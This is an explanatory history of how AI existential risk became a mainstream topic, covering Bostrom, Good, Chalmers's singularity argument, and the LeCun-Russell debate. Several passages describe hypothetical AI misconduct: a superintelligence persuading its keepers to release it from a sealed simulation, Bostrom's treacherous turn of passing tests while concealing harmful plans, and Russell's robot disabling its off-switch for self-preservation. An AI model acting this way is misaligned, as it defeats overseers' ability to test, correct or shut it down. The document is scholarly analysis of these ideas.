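# How existential risk from artificial intelligence entered mainstream debate

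## What "existential risk from AI" means and where the idea came from

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People who take this possibility seriously usually argue that companies are trying to build machines that outthink people in nearly every field, that nobody has a reliable way to make such a machine pursue what its makers intend, and that a mistake with something that powerful might be impossible to correct. Critics dispute every step of this argument, and some think other harms of AI deserve more attention. For most of its history, the idea interested mainly a handful of mathematicians and science fiction writers, and then an internet subculture. Governments, legislators and economists now debate it too.

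### Wider than extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), which classifies dangers by scope and intensity. A danger's scope is personal, local or global, depending on whether it threatens one person, a group or all of humankind. Its intensity is "endurable" if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if they cannot. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

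The words after "or" make existential risk broader than extinction risk, which is the risk that every human dies. A war could wreck industrial civilisation but leave survivors, whose descendants might never rebuild it because earlier generations had already used up the easily accessible coal and oil. Or a small group could control the first superintelligent machine and use it to impose its own values on the world permanently, possibly without killing anyone. Bostrom counts both as existential disasters because the damage would be permanent. By the same test, a Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years and then fell would not be one, however horrible, since humanity could eventually recover.

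A machine built on Earth is arguably Earth-originating intelligent life, so under this wording, an AI that killed every human and carried on would not have annihilated such life. Whether the disaster counts as existential then depends on whose potential the definition covers. Most people who use the term now say "humanity" instead of "Earth-originating intelligent life".

Risk here means risk given what people know at the time. Bostrom's first man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, before which there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts the test anyway because the people who ran it had to act on what they knew. Someone can therefore consistently call AI an existential risk without predicting a disaster, whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%.

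### The other terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people do. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, quote Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better still at making improvements. This process might lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. The singularity is the period of very rapid change that would follow. Many writers, including Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, treat the intelligence explosion and the singularity as the same thing.

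Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Burden et al. call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which might be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By that definition, a machine that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned, but it could still bring about the permanent tyranny in Bostrom's example. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Officials tend to use this phrase where others say "takeover".

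### From Butler to Good

Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, trace the first mention of human extinction by self-improving machines to an 1863 essay by the English novelist Samuel Butler. Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, cited Butler in a talk for BBC radio, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He observed that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, and concluded that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a milder remark Turing made that year, that even if people kept the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel "greatly humbled". Neither remark explains why a machine would work against the people who built it.

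Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closer to an explanation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. He cited checkers programs that adjusted their strategy based on past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

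Wiener saw two dangers in machines of this kind. They act so fast that people who could switch them off may not realise they should until it is too late. They also do exactly what their instructions specify. A bottle factory set to maximise production can bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine that learned strategy from war games might sacrifice the country to win, if the rules for victory left out something the country cared about. Wiener advised making sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one people really want. This is now called the alignment problem, and it can arise in a machine with no malice and little intelligence, such as the bottle factory.

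Unlike Wiener, I. J. Good had an argument that machines would become vastly cleverer than people. Good was a statistician who had broken codes alongside Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one, and he thought it would lead either to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". The famous version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

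The argument for the first round of improvement is hard to fault. If people can build the machine, and it is a much better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, including itself. But an explosion requires further rounds, with gains that don't shrink from each generation to the next. Good wrote "unquestionably" instead of giving a reason to expect this. The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing premises explicit when he reconstructed the argument in 2010.

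Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him often leave out this condition. The condition is also strange, because a machine that tells people how to control it is already under their control, at least for the moment. Good borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might instead do harm on that scale.

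His record as a forecaster is mixed. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. But he expected the first one to rest on a very large artificial neural network, to learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement, and to handle language with ease, which fairly describes today's leading systems. He also proposed connecting the artificial neurons with miniature radio transmitters, an idea that was not widely adopted. His view of the stakes changed too. The 1965 paper opens by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat later obtained a biographical note that Good had written in 1998, in the third person. Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good had come to suspect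 "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. The note contains no worked-out argument, but rivalry between countries has been part of the debate ever since.

### From science fiction to a journal article

Good complained that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed the intelligence explosion. The subject later became known as the "singularity", a word John von Neumann had used in the 1950s. Burden et al. credit a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, with popularizing the term. Vinge drew on Good's argument and described more of the possible consequences, including the "physical extinction of the human race" if nobody could prevent or confine the singularity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil saw the singularity as good news and predicted it for 2045.

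In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the warning to readers of *Wired* magazine in an article called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He proposed holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (quoted in Beard and Torres, 2024, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*).

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom treats the dangerous technologies as the way to a much better future, so he asks how to survive their development rather than how to stop it. He divides existential risks into four classes by outcome. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into anything beyond the human. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is a posthuman civilisation that slowly loses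 what made it valuable.

AI appears among both the bangs and the shrieks in Bostrom's 2002 paper, but it heads neither list. He ranked the bangs roughly by likelihood, mainly to start a discussion, and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. He gave the example of a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, and kills the person who asked. The example combines the problem in Wiener's bottle factory with the kind of machine Good described. Bostrom also thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster from all causes combined below 25%, though he offered this as a subjective opinion and not as the result of a calculation.

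Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, did more than any other writer to make AI the centre of the subject. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. According to Burden et al., he seems at first to have believed that people could control a superintelligence if they could make it "Friendly", meaning benevolent and on the whole beneficial to humanity. The institute later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and worked on its dangers instead.

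Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky warned against assuming that an AI would have human motives, whether kind or cruel. Bostrom later generalised this warning in his "orthogonality thesis", the claim that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence. Yudkowsky also distinguished two kinds of failure that Wiener had not separated in his advice about purposes. Builders may give the machine a bad goal because they are wrong about what would be good, or they may choose a good goal but write a program that pursues something else.

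### Three waves of researchers

Different groups promoted this idea for different reasons. Beard and Torres divide the study of existential risk up to 2020 into three waves, but they caution that many scholars moved between waves and that no wave replaced the one before.

The first was transhumanist. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and Bostrom's paper originated among them. In May 2001 he announced a presentable version on the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, before a planned talk on it at a conference in Berlin. A peer-reviewed journal published the paper the following March, when Bostrom was in the philosophy department at Yale. These origins explain why the definition includes the word "potential". If the future might hold vast numbers of flourishing posthumans, then missing that future is a catastrophe even if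 nobody dies. The origins also limited the audience, because most people do not share the transhumanist goal. Beard and Torres think many would find a field built on it absurd.

Effective altruism brought the second wave, from about 2009. Its members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them came to accept longtermism, the view that protecting the future matters enormously because most people who will ever live may live in it. Beard and Torres cite a calculation of Bostrom's that starts from 10^54 possible future years of life and assumes only a 1% chance that this estimate is right. Cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point (10^-20) is then worth 10^54 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^32 expected years of life. Longtermists have concluded that almost nothing else is as important. Some critics think the same calculation refutes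 the method, because a theory that lets such a tiny probability outweigh the needs of everyone alive is probably mistaken.

Effective altruists judged each problem by how important, neglected and tractable it was. Few people were working on how to control a superintelligence, so effective altruists could rank AI first without thinking it the likeliest disaster. Their money and recruits supported the older institutes and helped found new ones, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (2012) and the Future of Life Institute (2014). Beard and Torres worry that this money may have discouraged some researchers from voicing their doubts.

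The third wave came from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its members object to tracing the end of the world back to a single cause. Disaster researchers distinguish the hazard (a volcano erupts) from the exposure (dust dims the sun everywhere) and the vulnerability (farming fails), and they point out that a small shock can bring down a fragile society. Applied to AI, this approach shifts attention from a runaway superintelligence to how increasingly powerful systems interact with the societies that use them, including malicious use. The philosopher and lawyer Karin Kuhlemann argued more sharply that the field prefers "sexy" risks, such as AI, to slow ones, such as soil erosion. Sexy risks strike suddenly, fit neatly into one discipline and flatter human ingenuity. Beard and Torres write as participants and place some of Torres's own work in the third wave, so there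 is reason to be slightly cautious about their harsher criticisms of the first two.

By their account, the subject went from "crazy and outlandish" to mainstream attention in about five years. An idea has entered the mainstream when journals publish arguments for and against it, governments negotiate over how to word it, legislators define it and the public argues about it. People can do all of this while accepting only part of the idea, or none of it. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, the cosmologist Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe", but also gave civilisation perhaps an even chance of surviving the next hundred years.

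## Chalmers's 2010 paper: the singularity in academic philosophy

Few academic philosophers had written about the intelligence explosion before 2009, when David Chalmers, a philosopher of consciousness, gave a talk on it at the Singularity Summit in New York. In *The Singularity*, a long article that grew out of the talk, Chalmers (2010) complained that scholars had left Good's argument to internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. He guessed that they had avoided it because it seemed speculative. He claimed little originality for the ideas. His contribution was to set them out as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

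### From AI to AI+ to AI++

In the paper, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", Chalmers's label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. People will create AI before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after.
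3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after.

It follows that AI++ will exist "before too long". Chalmers attaches the words "absent defeaters" to every line, including the conclusion.

Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. Enthusiasts such as Vinge, who expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, had been much bolder. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance by 2100. The long deadlines make the premises easier to accept but remove most of the urgency, because a reader could accept the whole argument and still expect no human-level AI for 200 years.

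A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. A ceiling on intelligence would not be a defeater, because the systems would then lack that ability and one of the premises would be false. Without this restriction, the argument would amount only to the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

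Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people, or the smarter-than-human AI systems themselves, might choose not to build anything more intelligent. But he doubted that a ban would hold forever. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, cadets and staff generally agreed that their government would not try to prevent such research, because a foreign power might then build these systems first. I. J. Good had come to a similar view by 1998.

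Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce a person's behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. The philosopher John Searle had objected that a simulated brain might lack a mind. Chalmers sidesteps this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

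The second premise requires people to reach AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction has produced every human so far, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar drawback, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programmers can, however, improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers thought that if AI was possible at all, some process of learning or artificial evolution could probably produce it.

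### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers identified the assumption behind it, which he called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, the machine is at least 10% better at design, so it can build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same. After *n* generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of at least 1.1^*n*. Chalmers suggests 100 times human intelligence as an example of what might count as AI++. Since ln 100 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.3, the machines would pass that level by the 49th generation.

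Now suppose the gain in intelligence halves with each generation, as in Chalmers's series of 10%, 5%, 2.5%. The two cases compare as follows, with human intelligence set at 100.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

In the right-hand column, the product 100 × 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never exceeds about 121.4. Every machine in that column still designs a better one, as Good said it would, so his premise can be true without an intelligence explosion.

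Shrinking gains do not always produce a ceiling. If they fall more slowly, with each generation's gain equal to 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence grows without limit. But it takes about 620 generations to double, which is too slow to call an explosion.

Chalmers defends the thesis briefly. He expects a 10% gain in ability to bring breakthroughs worth more than 10%. His example is Turing, whose design ability he thinks was only somewhat greater than an average person's, but who designed a computer where the average person would have designed "nothing of importance".

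The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults with this example. It comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and sceptics do not deny that progress was fast then. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

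Thorstad also cites evidence that returns shrink. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip by adding far more money and people, even though the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. This is good evidence that improvements get harder to find, but weaker evidence against an explosion, because machines that do research would also add to the supply of researchers. Whether that supply would grow fast enough to offset the falling productivity is an empirical question that Turing's example doesn't settle.

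Chalmers also has a fallback argument based on speed. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and their designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, so infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. Physical limits would end this long before speed became infinite. Still, Chalmers argues that a modest gain in intelligence combined with an enormous gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion. Thorstad would reply that hardware also depends on mines, factories and power supplies, and that one slow stage can delay all the others.

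### Good values and a sealed world

Chalmers lists possible benefits of a singularity, including a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, and possible dangers, including an end to the human race and an arms race of warring machines. He does not try to weigh the benefits against the dangers. He concludes only that even a small chance of a singularity makes it worth thinking about how to influence the outcome.

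One difficulty is deciding whose point of view counts. Replacing humans with machines would plausibly be bad for humans, but Chalmers sees a case that it would be objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity.

Chalmers's main advice for protecting human interests is to get the machines' values right. If a machine values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, he writes, "we cannot expect humans to survive in the long run". He would prefer the first AI+ to be an emulated or enhanced human, whose values would at least be familiar. Failing that, he thinks designers should give the machine values such as human survival, obedience to human commands, peace and justice.

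Chalmers saw several ways that an attempt to give machines good values could fail. A machine whose goal is to fulfil human values might change those values to make them easier to fulfil. If the machine learns or evolves, its makers cannot program its values directly and can only reward some kinds of behaviour. Even a machine with good values might fail to pass them on, for instance if an emergency forced it to build a successor in a hurry. Yudkowsky wanted a mathematical proof that a machine and all its descendants would stay benign. Chalmers considered this an ideal to aim for but thought it optimistic to expect such a proof before such machines were built. He also suggested making early systems averse to creating successors, which would give people time to study each generation.

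Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If he was right, an explosion of intelligence might bring an explosion of morality with it. David Hume held that a being could be perfectly rational and want anything at all. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain, and he pointed out that this old dispute might now have enormous practical consequences.

Chalmers's second safeguard is to test the machines in a simulated world before letting them act in the real one. In the ideal version, which he calls the "leakproof singularity", nothing can leave the simulation until people are satisfied that the machines inside are benign.

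He then argues against the idea. A machine that nobody observes is useless, and observing it lets information out. People also control the exit, so a machine that can talk to them can try to persuade them to open it, perhaps by describing how many lives it could save in the coming days. Even without talking, a superintelligence with access to human texts could work out human psychology and behave in whatever way would get it released. The seal therefore also has to keep out information about people, but the design of the simulated world may still hold clues about its designers. Chalmers concludes that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would.

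He still recommends simulation for the early stages, when the machines are less capable, because it is safer than starting with robots. He advises against switching off a simulation that goes badly, since if the machines in it are conscious, that would be "a form of genocide". He considers slowing its clock acceptable. Developers have since abandoned one of his conditions by training today's leading systems on huge quantities of human writing.

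### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two special issues to the paper. Awret, the guest editor, recalls in *Introduction* (2012) that he and Chalmers agreed on the project at a party during a 2010 conference on consciousness in Tucson. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted 26 commentaries. About four wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. Since Awret had invited many of the contributors, the count is not a survey of academic opinion. The four enthusiasts were three AI researchers and a physicist, and none of the nine academic philosophers who took part endorsed the claim as strongly.

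Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, disputed the third premise. According to Chalmers, he objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit, as in the right-hand column of the table. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each machine must exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. This answers the logical objection but leaves open whether real machines would meet the definition. Chalmers conceded that the issue was "certainly nontrivial" and was disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Judging by Awret's summary, another AI researcher, Igor Aleksander, had at least raised it by arguing that more intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design.

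A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley proposed a good test of the thesis. A "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher would also be better at teaching teachers, so it could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" should follow. Hardly anyone would believe this, probably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Someone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why designing machines is different. Chalmers thought the difference might be that the human brain limits what teachers can achieve, but he agreed that the analogy deserved thought.

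The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Human capacities have been growing for a long time, and he expected ordinary growth to lead to superintelligence within centuries. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years. He said this might produce people at the level of AI+, but nothing like the gap between a human and a mouse. Hanson was also relying on cultural and economic growth speeding up, but Chalmers said that Hanson had given no argument for such an enormous acceleration.

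Hanson saw the danger from machines as a new version of the conflict between old and young, which societies already manage through law and contracts. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer machines far more powerful than themselves, or that the machines would have much reason to obey human law. He cited past encounters between invading and indigenous societies. His argument seems stronger, since people would gain little from contracts they could not enforce.

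The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that if superintelligent beings are likely to exist, they have probably run many simulations of people, and so we are probably living in one. In that case, our creators can be expected to destroy us before we build anything that threatens them. Chalmers answered that most simulations would probably run unobserved and pose little danger to the beings running them. In any case, the destruction Prinz described would be a catastrophe, and Chalmers's argument already allows for catastrophes as defeaters.

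The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence devised by humans will be centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about. His 2010 paper had already offered a version of the argument that does not rely on a general measure of intelligence. It uses programming ability instead, assuming that better programmers can create still better ones and that this ability goes along with others that matter, such as doing science or waging war.

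Dennett and McDermott both thought the singularity distracted from more pressing subjects. Dennett preferred to discuss people's dependence on the internet, and McDermott preferred to discuss environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers answered that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, and that this would leave "millions to think about the environment".

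The symposium gained the idea a respectable hearing in philosophy but not general acceptance. Contributors discussed its dangers relatively little. About twelve of the commentaries dealt mainly with whether a singularity or AI would happen at all, and only three with how to make it go well. Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, praised the paper warmly but read it as "a mystery story of sorts" about Chalmers's own views on consciousness. He was not persuaded by its official subject, the singularity. Dennett (2015), in an essay also called *The Singularity*, wrote that the idea had "the earmarks of an urban legend".

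### The computer scientists' panel

Computer scientists had considered the same question shortly before Chalmers published, and most of them were unimpressed. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* page lists Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, all leading researchers, among the members.

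One of the panel's three groups examined the pace of progress and fears about control. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". They associate these ideas with futurists, novels and films. The group suggested a campaign to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and to direct attention to shorter-term problems. The other two groups worked on such problems, including privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability for machines' mistakes.

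The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman chose the place partly for that association. They stressed, however, that the biologists had faced a sudden new power to alter genes and were in the middle of a moratorium on research, while AI was progressing gracefully and its own practitioners found the pace somewhat disappointing.

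The interim report gives no other reason for scepticism, and this one bears more on when powerful AI might arrive than on whether it would be dangerous. Horvitz and Selman do not say which step of Good's argument the panel rejected. They also give no timescale for the panel's scepticism, so it may not conflict with Chalmers, who allowed centuries. AI researchers treated talk of an intelligence explosion as something to reassure the public about, and the report is better evidence of that attitude than of the idea's merits.

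The panel did not dismiss the subject completely. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely the different versions were. Members also generally supported research on verifying what complex systems might do, to reduce unexpected behaviour. Horvitz (2014) traces a much longer project, the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, back to the panel's study.

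In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, and that the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed too alarmist. He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)".

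## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the 2015 open letter

Chalmers and his critics argued mostly about whether superintelligence would arrive. In *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in July 2014, Nick Bostrom asked what such a machine would do and why people might be unable to stop it. The book reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books that August. In the eighth chapter, Bostrom asks whether the default outcome is doom, by which he means existential catastrophe in roughly the sense of his 2002 paper.

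### Goals, means and power

The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. Bostrom had already defended this thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A machine could have this skill to a superhuman degree while its only final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

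Bostrom answers the objection that a machine that clever would notice how pointless its goal was. He argues that even if there are moral facts that every fully rational being would obey, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the ability to grasp them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

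This defence works because the thesis is only that a superintelligence with an absurd goal is possible, regardless of how likely one is. Bostrom adds separately that a machine that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That was plausible if programmers had to write the goal in code. It is less obvious for today's leading systems, which learn from human writing and human feedback.

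The second step is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so very different machines would probably pursue them. Bostrom lists five. A machine has reason to keep existing so that it can continue working towards its final goal. It has reason to keep that goal, because a future version with a different goal would stop pursuing the present one. It also has reason to become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom avoided the phrase because it suggests an inner urge, and a goal can be useful without one, as filing a tax return is.

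A machine with a modest goal could still seek more and more resources. Bostrom imagines one that must make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as it had no better use for them. He allows exceptions. For example, a machine might change its own goals to win the trust of trading partners, and one that faces equally powerful rivals might find that expansion isn't worthwhile.

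The third step in Bostrom's argument is that the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it shape the future as it liked. This depends heavily on how fast the machine improves. If it went from human level to far beyond it in a few days, no rival could catch up, but many could if it took several decades. Thorstad's doubts about self-improvement therefore weaken this step more than they weaken the claims about goals and means.

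Together, these steps explain how a machine could destroy people without malice, as the one in Bostrom's 2002 paper does when given only a mathematical problem to solve. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that a superintelligence with almost any final goal would want the resources that people live on, and that people might be no more able to negotiate with it than chimpanzees are with humans.

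### Why good behaviour proves little

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes how an AI could pass its developers' tests and still be dangerous. In Bostrom's scenario, driverless cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general system in a sealed environment, see excellent results and let it out. The system may then take what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which an AI that cooperated while it was weak strikes once it is strong.

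Bostrom illustrates this with an AI whose final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and making money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If it could not yet get away with implanting them, it might hide the idea.

Bostrom gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate why the AI's behavior changes. Suppose good service gives the sponsor 60 units of happiness and the electrodes would give 100. If the AI tries to implant them and fails, the engineers switch it off and the sponsor gets nothing. With a probability *q* of success, the attempt yields 100*q* units on average, which is more than good service yields only when *q* is above 0.6. At *q* = 0.1 the AI therefore provides good service, and at *q* = 0.9 it tries to implant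 the electrodes, although its goal is the same. Tests in a sealed environment only show what it does when *q* is low.

By the same reasoning, the researchers can learn little from the tests. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the AI is dangerous. If a dangerous AI would pass every test, just as a safe one would, the chance is still 20% after a thousand passes.

Some readers of the book noticed that if good behaviour is never evidence of safety, no record of good behaviour could reassure anyone, and people could suspect the machines they already have. But good behaviour is some evidence of safety if a dangerous AI sometimes gives itself away. If such an AI would fail each test half the time, a single pass cuts the 20% to about 11%, and ten independent passes cut it to about 0.02%. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest against reassurance that comes only from watching the behaviour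 of a machine that already understands its situation. It is weaker if researchers can study machines that are still bad at concealment, or can inspect a machine's inner workings.

### LeCun on drives, Ng on Mars

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then directed AI research at Facebook, gave the best-known objection in a September 2015 interview for the BBC's *Intelligent Machines*. He said people hurt each other because evolution gave them an instinct for self-preservation and a need for food, which leads to a need for power. He saw "absolutely no reason" to build robots with the same drives. He made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019).

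This is a convincing answer to films about robot uprisings, but not to Bostrom. He agreed that machines need not share any human motive, and he began his 2012 article by warning against assuming that they would. He claimed that self-preservation could arise as a means to some other end.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued to LeCun in a 2019 exchange that a robot needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. The exchange is preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a simple mathematical model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the reward is 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability *p*, the robot's expected reward is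 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button first. However small *p* is, the best plan includes pressing the button.

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world. Parlons Futur quotes him as saying that people clever enough to build superintelligent machines would have to be foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He has a point in the coffee model. If the designer subtracts 0.05 for pressing the button, the robot doesn't press it when *p* is 0.01, since 0.99 is greater than 0.95. But it does when *p* is 0.1, since 0.95 is greater than 0.9. The designer has to make the penalty large enough and also think of every other way the robot might avoid being switched off, such as locking the door.

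Russell was right that self-preservation does not require a drive. His model does not settle whether real systems will pursue a single reward so relentlessly, or whether designers will foresee the loopholes. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* often sides with Russell but says LeCun's side makes some good points, and warns that the exchange may confuse newcomers.

Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel and was leading research at the Chinese company Baidu, objected in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison suggests that the problem is very distant and that people will have plenty of warning.

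Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, answer this kind of objection by comparing safety research to home insurance. A household insures against fire without expecting one, because the chance is not negligible and the premium is small. They add that experts have badly misjudged how far off a technology is. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. This argument justifies a modest research budget but not a halt to AI research, which would cost far more and which they did not propose.

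### From a newspaper article to an open letter

The public argument began shortly before the book came out. In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article with Russell, and the British newspaper *The Independent* ran it at the start of May. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

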